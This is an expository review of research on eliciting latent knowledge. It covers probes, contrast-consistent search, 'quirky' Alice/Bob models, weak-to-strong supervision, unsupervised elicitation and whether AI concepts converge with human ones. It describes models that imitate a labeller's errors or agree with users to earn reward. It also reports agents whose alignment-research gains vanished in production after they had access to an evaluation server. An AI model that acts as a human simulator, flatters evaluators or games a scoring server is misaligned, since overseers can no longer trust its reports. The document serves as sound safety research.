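sin(ωa + ωb) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

Here the frequency ω sets how far around the circle each step goes. On the clock, one step is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2. The network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

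With 113 numbers spread around a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. At a frequency thirty times higher, the neighbours score about −0.10, but some numbers farther away score close to 1. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the right answer stand out from both its neighbours and the numbers farther away. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda's group found between three and eight frequencies in each network.

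This explanation is much shorter than a list of answers. A complete table would take roughly 87,000 bits, since there are 12,769 pairs of numbers and each answer takes about 6.8 bits. The five frequencies can be written in about 30 bits, and the formulas need only a few lines. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the method as "completely understandable". However, a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large, and the method never needs the quantities in those steps. Discovering the method took researchers considerable effort, which the code length of the finished explanation does not include.

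Training also provides a small example of a penalty favouring a shorter program. The network first memorises its training examples, then develops the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* explains that weight decay later removes the memorised solution because it is more complex. But both of these solutions fit the training labels equally well, whereas a direct translator and a human simulator fit them unequally if some of the labels are wrong.

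Other networks also use trigonometric methods for modular addition, though the details vary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that two-layer networks combine frequencies through a kind of majority vote. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. Changing the training settings can produce apparently different mechanisms, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues are versions of a single algorithm. These results show that an unfamiliar representation doesn't have to be hard to explain. They are weaker evidence about the messy structure that Christiano and colleagues worry about most, because modular addition has an exact mathematical structure that a network can use.

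### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

A probe can also fail because the network never computes the quantity that people want to know. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

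F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to report this force. When they gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

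If the network never computes forces, a direct translator has no forces to report. A reporter that calculated them from the planet's position and mass would be doing the physics itself, which ELK doesn't require. A researcher who saw only that a probe needed a lot of data to learn the force could easily conclude that the network's concept of force is hard to translate, when the network has no such concept.

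The experiment doesn't prove that the concept is missing. The comparison model received the masses directly, while the transformer saw only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions may not have contained all the information needed to calculate the force. Further training also tests how the network learns a new task, not whether its activations already contain a quantity. Vafa and colleagues chose further training because a probe may find several possible descriptions of the world in a network's activations without showing which one the network uses.

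They found a related problem in Othello when they trained networks to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. They suggest that the networks recover only "enough of" the board to work out what is legal. Othello-GPT may take a similar shortcut, since Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe can read the whole board correctly. A network can therefore predict legal moves almost perfectly even if we can't reliably get the answer to a simple question about a particular disc from it.

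### Changing the predictor

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues represented positions. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the network started with an unrelated code for each interval. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these codes with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate distances well enough to work out the force.

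Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding a little noise to make them more robust. In their simplified simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, so unknown masses are no longer a problem. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The table gives approximate R² values for linear probes of the force and the orbit's shape.

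| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two past positions computes something very close to Newton's forces. A network given 100 fits an ellipse to the path, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and continues along the curve. The network with the longer history makes better predictions, and the orbit's shape is easier to read from it. The forces are harder to read, since the share of their variation that a linear probe misses rises from about 0.1% to 10%. Force and orbital shape are both human concepts, so a poor result for one of them doesn't show that the network's ontology as a whole has moved away from ours.

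On a simpler task, predicting a point that moves back and forth along a line, more training data made the positions easier to read with a linear probe, while more intervals made them harder. According to the fitted formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality. Making the network's internal codes wider helped only up to about eight dimensions.

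*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports an earlier finding that even a one-layer transformer represents the Othello board linearly, and that the representation is stronger in deeper networks. This is some evidence against the idea that larger predictors are always harder to translate, but the networks are tiny and the board stays the same as they grow.

None of these studies measures how the number of bits, labels or operations a translator needs changes as the predictor grows or as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they measure how well a linear probe of fixed form performs, not how much larger a better translator would have to be. Chawla and colleagues vary the rules and the names of the squares but don't measure what the translator requires. Researchers could fill this gap by using Voita and Titov's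 method to compute the code length for the same questions across a series of increasingly capable predictors. They would also have to try several sets of variables for each predictor, or they might mistake a poor choice of labels for an increase in what translation requires.

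## Experiments that set honest answers against imitated ones

In the experiments on small networks, the probes learned from correct labels. To find out whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator, researchers need questions on which the true answer and the labeller's answer differ. Most experiments so far use language models and questions with known answers, and the researchers withhold some of those answers during training.

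### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight pretrained models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a mistaken rule if it contained Bob. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 31 = 56 and accepts 25 + 31 = 66. To judge whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he checks whether its longitude is above zero, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

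Mallen and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer with Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set and tested it on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. The correct answer and the model's output are the same for Alice's questions, so a probe for either fits the training labels, but they differ for Bob's. A probe that gives the correct answer to Bob's questions behaves like a direct translator, while one that gives the model's output behaves like a human simulator, with Bob as the mistaken human.

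They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that each probe recovered:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to follow Bob's rule, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On the hard questions, the two probes averaged 0.53 and 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

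When Bob's name appeared, probes in the middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer, but probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. When Mallen and colleagues trained a final-layer probe on true labels for Bob's questions, it scored 0.862, against 0.867 for Alice's. The last layer therefore contained both answers, and training a probe on Alice's labels didn't determine which one it would read.

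To choose a layer without labels for Bob's questions, they took the earliest one where the probe's accuracy on Alice's questions was close to its best. This works if the network computes the truth before it computes Bob's answer. It would fail in ARC's thought experiment about a careful robber, where the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what happens.

The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, which might have been too little to disturb what the models already represented. However, retraining all the weights lowered the average share recovered only slightly, from 56% to 53%. A more important limitation is that both possible reporters are linear probes of the same size, so a penalty on length couldn't favor either one.

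### Searching for truth without labels

People can train such a probe only if they trust the labels on the easy questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the network's activations for each statement and subtracts the average for all statements with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, which we can call p(yes) and p(no). Training minimises the average over all questions of

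L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero. The loss doesn't specify which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

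Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage further mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find the right answer even when the model itself gave a wrong one.

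### Other features that pass the test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can be consistent in this way. Burns and colleagues had expected this of few features other than truth. Let h be 1 if a film review mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. When h is 1, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0, and it is also 0 when h is 0. A probe that detects mentions of dogs can therefore reach zero loss on a task about whether reviews are favourable.

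The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express h, or that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They randomly added "Banana" to half the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods no longer separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, but others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

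In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Another test never stated her opinion on the question, but earlier examples in the prompt showed that she dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give about companies, but did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

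These results look like human simulation, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the test with stated opinions, the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one after Alice's name. This wouldn't require the network to represent what Alice believes. Word matching can't easily explain the results of the test on companies, where the prompt contains no opinion to match.

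CCS did better on the quirky models, where it rarely switched to Bob's answers. It recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, so being able to use unlabelled questions gave it no advantage. On one model, varying the wording of the questions reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 67% to about zero.

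Stricter consistency checks might exclude more features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a method meant to remove prominent distractions by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding consistency conditions will be enough, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Any coherent set of beliefs passes the negation test as well as the truth does. Christiano and colleagues had the same worry about their own consistency checks.

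### Weak teachers and their mistakes

In 2023 Burns and another group of colleagues studied labels that contain errors. In their setup, weak-to-strong generalization, a small model labels examples for a larger one. The small model represents people supervising a system more capable than they are. A larger model that reproduced the small model's errors would be acting as a human simulator.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe their main result as partial success, because the student avoided some of the teacher's errors but not all of them. The student did better when it was first trained on unlabeled material related to the task. They take this as evidence that a student corrects its teacher when the intended concept is already prominent in the student, which makes following the concept simpler than fitting the mistakes.

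Whether a student learns its teacher's errors depends partly on their description length. Suppose a teacher labels 10,000 examples and gets 10% of them wrong. If the errors are random, specifying which labels are wrong takes about 4,700 bits, so a student is unlikely to learn them. If the teacher is wrong whenever a camera has been hacked, a short rule reproduces every error. The errors that matter in the SmartVault are systematic in this way, so success against random mistakes is weak evidence that a method can handle them.

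*Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a later attempt by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability. Claude agents then recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. It adds that the agents had access to a server that evaluated their methods. Such a server could not exist for questions that nobody can answer.

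### Letting the model supply the labels

Work on unsupervised elicitation removes the weak teacher and asks the pretrained model for labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise the score

U = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

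Here P is the pretrained model's probability for a label and α is a weight. An example of a contradiction is two different answers to the same sum both marked true. The score is high if the model can predict each label from the rest. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with CCS for comparison.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | CCS |
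|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | |

The reference labels are correct answers in every row except the one on helpfulness, where they come from crowdworkers. The blog post task separates truth from human judgement most clearly. Five people labelled the training examples and were right 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Prompting the model with their labels failed to bring out its ability, while ICM came close to matching the result with correct labels.

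Much of this success apparently comes simply from showing the model what kind of task it faces. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that showing a model several examples with random labels recovers 53–93% of the gap between its performance with no examples and with many correctly labeled ones. The article also warns that these techniques may fail where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong, which is when a human simulator would give the wrong answer.

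*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) equates the most coherent behaviour with the behaviour that has the shortest description when the pretrained model serves as the code. A search for coherent labels therefore penalises description length, but what the model already knows, including what it knows about people, adds nothing to that length. If the labels a particular kind of person would give have a shorter description under the model than the true labels, the search will favour imitation.

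Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was meant to fail. They asked which of two poems was better, having privately decided that the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. This comes closest to a mismatch between the model's concepts and those of the people asking, but the model does have a concept of the sun. It lacked only the information that "better" meant mentioning the sun, which a few labels could supply.

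### When something is more prominent than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, prompting and several other methods on harder data. In one test, the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

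They also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. A probe trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger did best, reaching an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, while no method that used the unbalanced data exceeded 0.75. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 on a model with 8 billion parameters. Combining unsupervised methods with easy labelled examples helped only sometimes.

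Other evidence on generalizing from easy questions to hard ones is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites work in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard data, and other work in which training on the hardest examples gave by far the largest gains. These studies measure whether a model gets better at a task, not whether it reports what it already represents.

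*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, whatever instructions came with the question. Even training directly on a harder task didn't always help. A probe's AUROC was about 1.0 on one task but about 0.8 on a task that involved counting over a list of cities, and most of the drop appeared with only three cities. As with the forces in the planetary experiment, the low score may only mean that the network hasn't computed the answer.

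### Telling the model who is judging

In August 2026, Harris and colleagues tried a different approach, evaluation-conditioned training, which attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any in the data and hope the model will behave accordingly.

The first experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on political writing that always had a progressive or conservative slant, with a label that named the slant. When tested with the label "UNBIASED", the model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased training. One Claude model wrote the training texts and a related one graded the results, which may have inflated the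 improvement.

The second experiment is closer to ELK. A model had to label a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as correct or incorrect, and its reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s.

| User's answer | Reward for saying "correct" | Reward for saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When s is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than correcting it. If the values are evenly spread, agreeing and correcting earn the same reward on average, so a model that isn't given s gains nothing by checking the sum, while a model that is given s gains by checking whenever s is below 1.

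Harris and colleagues then tested the models with a suggestibility of zero. Average accuracy was 73.8% with the correct labels, 51.5% without labels and 48.4% with shuffled ones, but the runs differed widely. In six of nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, while in the other three it kept agreeing with users.

The method in effect trains a model to simulate evaluators and then has it simulate one who can't be fooled. In the arithmetic task, that evaluator gives the true answer, and training has already rewarded true answers whenever s was low. In the SmartVault, people can't provide true answers about attacks they don't understand. The model might then answer as the best-informed person it can simulate would, which would make it the strongest human simulator and not a direct translator.

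### Varying the mismatch

Nearly all the concepts in these experiments come from human text. People write constantly about whether a sum is correct, where a city lies and whether a reviewer liked a film, and a single linear probe can often find these concepts. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations, but this concept also came from human text, since it was an ordinary English word.

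The mismatch is therefore close to zero, which makes honest translation easy, and imitation is also easy for a model trained on so much human text. The experiments show that when both are easy, the choice of layer, the prominence of other features and the pattern of labelling errors can determine which one results. They don't test whether imitation becomes easier than honest translation as the two ontologies diverge. Mallen and colleagues found that their probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models, but those models had learned from similar text and the questions stayed the same.

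A test of the crossover would need a simulated world in which researchers know every true answer, and a labeller who sees only part of that world and applies a fixed rule of inference that fails in predictable cases. Researchers could then vary the mismatch by passing the predictor's activations through a series of random but reversible layers before the reporter reads them. The layers would lose no information and leave the forecasts unchanged, but a direct translator would have to undo the scrambling. The reporter would also receive the labeller's view unscrambled, to keep the human simulator's task the same.

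At each level of scrambling, researchers would measure the code length of two reporters, a translator trained on the true answers and a simulator trained on the labeller's answers. They would then train a new reporter on questions the labeller gets right and test it on questions the labeller gets wrong. Suppose the translator takes 2,000 bits without scrambling and 3,000 more for each added layer, while the simulator always takes 10,000. If code length decides which kind of reporter training produces, the new reporter should answer honestly with two layers, where the translator takes 8,000 bits, and imitate the labeller with three, where the translator takes 11,000. If the test is repeated with some wrong labels in the training data, imitation should start with fewer layers, because the translator has extra loss on those labels.

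Artificial scrambling would show how training responds to a mismatch, but not whether better predictors develop one on their own. To test that, researchers would need to run the same comparison on a series of increasingly accurate predictors trained on raw measurements without human descriptions. They would also need to check that each predictor uses the quantity in question, for instance by editing the activations and seeing whether the forecasts change. Without that check, a reporter might imitate the labeller only because the network contained no true answer to read.

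## Measurements of whether concepts converge or drift as systems improve

Researchers have not yet run that comparison on a series of improving predictors, but they have done something close to it with existing networks. They give networks ranging from weak to strong the same pictures or sentences, then compare the activations with those of other networks or with data from people. These comparisons test an assumption behind the worst-case argument, that a predictor's concepts become less like human ones as the predictor improves, but they don't count the bits in a translator.

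### Three forecasts

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, better systems should settle on roughly the concepts people use and keep them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. Few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

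*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) reports how Olah, who is known for studying the insides of neural networks, expects models' concepts to change as the models improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones use confused concepts because they can't yet form good ones. The concepts become clearer as models approach human ability, then increasingly alien once models pass it. On this view, a translator would be shortest for systems about as capable as people and would start to lengthen at the point where people could no longer check the answers.

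Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI doesn't think in human concepts at all, and he expects no intermediate stage at which its concepts are easy to translate. He argues that even the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were probably so alien that little would translate if we could read them.

As systems improve, their similarity to people should therefore rise and stay high, rise and then fall, or stay low throughout. Only tests of systems that are better than people at the task can distinguish the first two forecasts.

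### Counting shared neighbours

A network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Comparing two networks' lists number by number is useless, since one may have 768 numbers and the other 4,096, in no common order. Huh and colleagues compare which items each network places close together. They take pictures with captions, embed the pictures with a vision model and the captions with a language model, and find each item's k nearest neighbours in both. The score is

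average over all items of (number of neighbours both models chose) / k

The measure is 1 if the models always give the same neighbours and 0 if they never do. This invented example has six items and k = 1.

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Basketball | Lemon | 0 |
| Lemon | Tennis ball | Orange | 0 |
| Basketball | Orange | Tennis ball | 0 |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Basketball | 0 |
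| Violin | Cello | Cello | 1 |
| Cello | Violin | Violin | 1 |

The score is 2/6, or 0.33. The vision model groups the first four items by shape and colour, and the language model groups them by use. Removing the lemon and the tennis ball raises the score to 1, although neither model has changed. With only four items left, both models match the orange with the basketball, because a violin is even less like an orange.

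Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and set k to 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. They also compared 78 vision models with one another. Those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from each other.

The highest score between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. This means they shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 of ten expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a large difference still to be explained.

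They also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Consider a learner trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Its best strategy is to give observations a and b the similarity

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 8. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and captions, so a learner that sees only pictures and a learner that reads only captions arrive at the same similarities.

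Observations in different forms, such as images and text, don't match up one to one. No caption contains everything in a photograph of an eclipse, and a written belief in free speech is hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that such gaps limit how far two models can agree. Similar gaps would limit agreement between people and a predictor with sensors that people never read.

### Corrections to the score

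Large models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. Some similarity measures give unrelated embeddings a positive score, which grows as the embeddings get longer relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A high score by chance becomes more likely as models gain layers, because the number of comparisons rises from 288 for two models with 12 and 24 layers to 3,200 for two with 40 and 80.

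To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they set a threshold that unrelated data would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. Suppose a large model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a small one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.19, so the small model is the better aligned of the two.

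They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the language models' ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which compares overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

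Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are increasingly similar in which items they represent as close together, but not in how close those items are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports a link between performance and similarity only when similarity is measured by the nearest-neighbour score.

The agreement may extend beyond close neighbours, though. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length for each model, then checked which links appeared in both models' trees. Some of these links span large gaps between groups. After correction, the overlap still generally grew with the models' capacity. When the lengths of the links also had to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

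### Finer distinctions and newer models

The orange and the basketball matched only because the collection held nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same thing had happened with the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs by drawing the models' neighbours from a much larger collection.

| Items to choose from | Score for 10 neighbours | Score for 1 neighbour |
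|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With 15 million items, the two models share fewer than one in a hundred nearest neighbours. If the number of neighbours compared is instead kept at 1% of the collection, the score stays about the same as the collection grows. Both models place a car near other cars, but its nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose in one model and a car of the same make in the other.

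*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the fall is at least partly an effect of keeping k fixed, since ten neighbours out of millions is a much stricter test than ten out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues partly answer this by showing that similar models can pass the stricter test. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

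Missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap either. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs, but longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of items by distance and compared the rankings. Agreement between language and vision models reached only 51–58% of the level that vision models reached with one another. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, it reached 77–85%. This is slightly at odds with the idea that models agree on broad categories and differ on details, although the two percentages are relative to different ceilings.

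The upward trend is also disputed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and extended the trend line from older models to recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, alignment scores had levelled off, and the line predicted the recent models' alignment less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks, which measure something closer to text prediction.

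Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between knowledge scores and alignment with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions matter more than long ones. But a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation, and alignment had no significant link with skill at mathematics.

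Their scores also give some idea of what counts as high. Language and vision models shared a little over 30% of their neighbours on the better captions, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. On the Wikipedia pairs, about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions captured most of the agreement between language and vision. A translator could ignore the other dimensions if those 100 held the concepts people ask about, but the comparison doesn't show that they do.

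### What shared neighbours leave out

A diamond and a good replica look almost the same in a photograph, so a vision model should place them close together. Two models can give images nearly all the same neighbours even if only one of the models represents the replica as a fake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a version of this difficulty that philosophers call the disjunction problem. An internal state that responds to both diamonds and good replicas may stand for "diamond", in which case responding to a replica is an error, or for "diamond or replica", in which case the response is correct. Measures based on correlation can't settle which it stands for, because a second network that responds to the same things will match the first on either reading.

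The choice between a direct translator and a human simulator has the same form, because the two differ only when something looks like a diamond but isn't one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share much of their semantic structure but rejects the Platonic account of why. It argues that the underlying distribution of events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

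### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Shared structure is more useful if it lets someone build a translator. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. They trained the translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, using different passages for each model, so the training data contained no matched pairs.

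The translator, vec2vec, maps both models' embeddings into a shared space and out again. Its training has four goals. A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. Mapping an embedding into the shared space and straight back out should return the original, as should translating it into the other model's space and back. Passages whose embeddings were close together should stay close after translation.

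They then checked whether each translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 in its batch. Across 20 combinations of source and target, it was 82–100% of the time. Six of those combinations are weaker evidence because they involve three models built on the same underlying network, BERT, and the untranslated embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time. In the other 14, the untranslated embeddings almost never matched, while vec2vec's translations matched at least 82% of the time.

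This is good evidence that some translations need no labels, though they may need a lot of unlabelled data. Translations may also be short. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the neural translator with a linear transformation. A linear map between two 768-dimensional spaces has about 590,000 weights. At 16 bits per weight, it is roughly 0.5% as long as an embedding model with 110 million parameters.

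The results vary much more on unfamiliar text. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and answers from Wikipedia and tested it on medical records. For some pairs of models, the translation still found the right record 100% of the time. For one pair, it did so only 1% of the time, and the right record ranked about 1,400th on average. Yet the average similarity between translation and target was 0.82, almost the same as on the familiar text. Medical records probably resemble one another closely, so a translation can be close to the right record but even closer to others.

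This setting is also easier than the one ELK addresses, because both models are similar networks that learned from human writing and each can supply a million vectors on request. People can describe their concepts only in sentences, and using sentences introduces a model of what people write, so the translation might just imitate that writing.

### Features that change from run to run

The comparisons so far treat an embedding as a whole. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to split it into separate concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list. Each direction, or feature, is a candidate concept, which researchers try to name by looking at the inputs that activate it.

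Two autoencoders trained on the same activations would learn the same features if the network had one definite set of concepts and the method found them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the two directions were similar enough. The pairs shared 42% of about 33,000 features for a language model with 160 million parameters, and 30% of 131,000 features for one with 8 billion.

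Some of the features without a partner were meaningful. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run.

Longer lists also overlapped less, and Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a single feature in a small autoencoder splits into several more specific features in a larger one. Longer training increased the overlap. An older design was more stable, and earlier studies that used it with shorter lists found that over 90% of features recurred.

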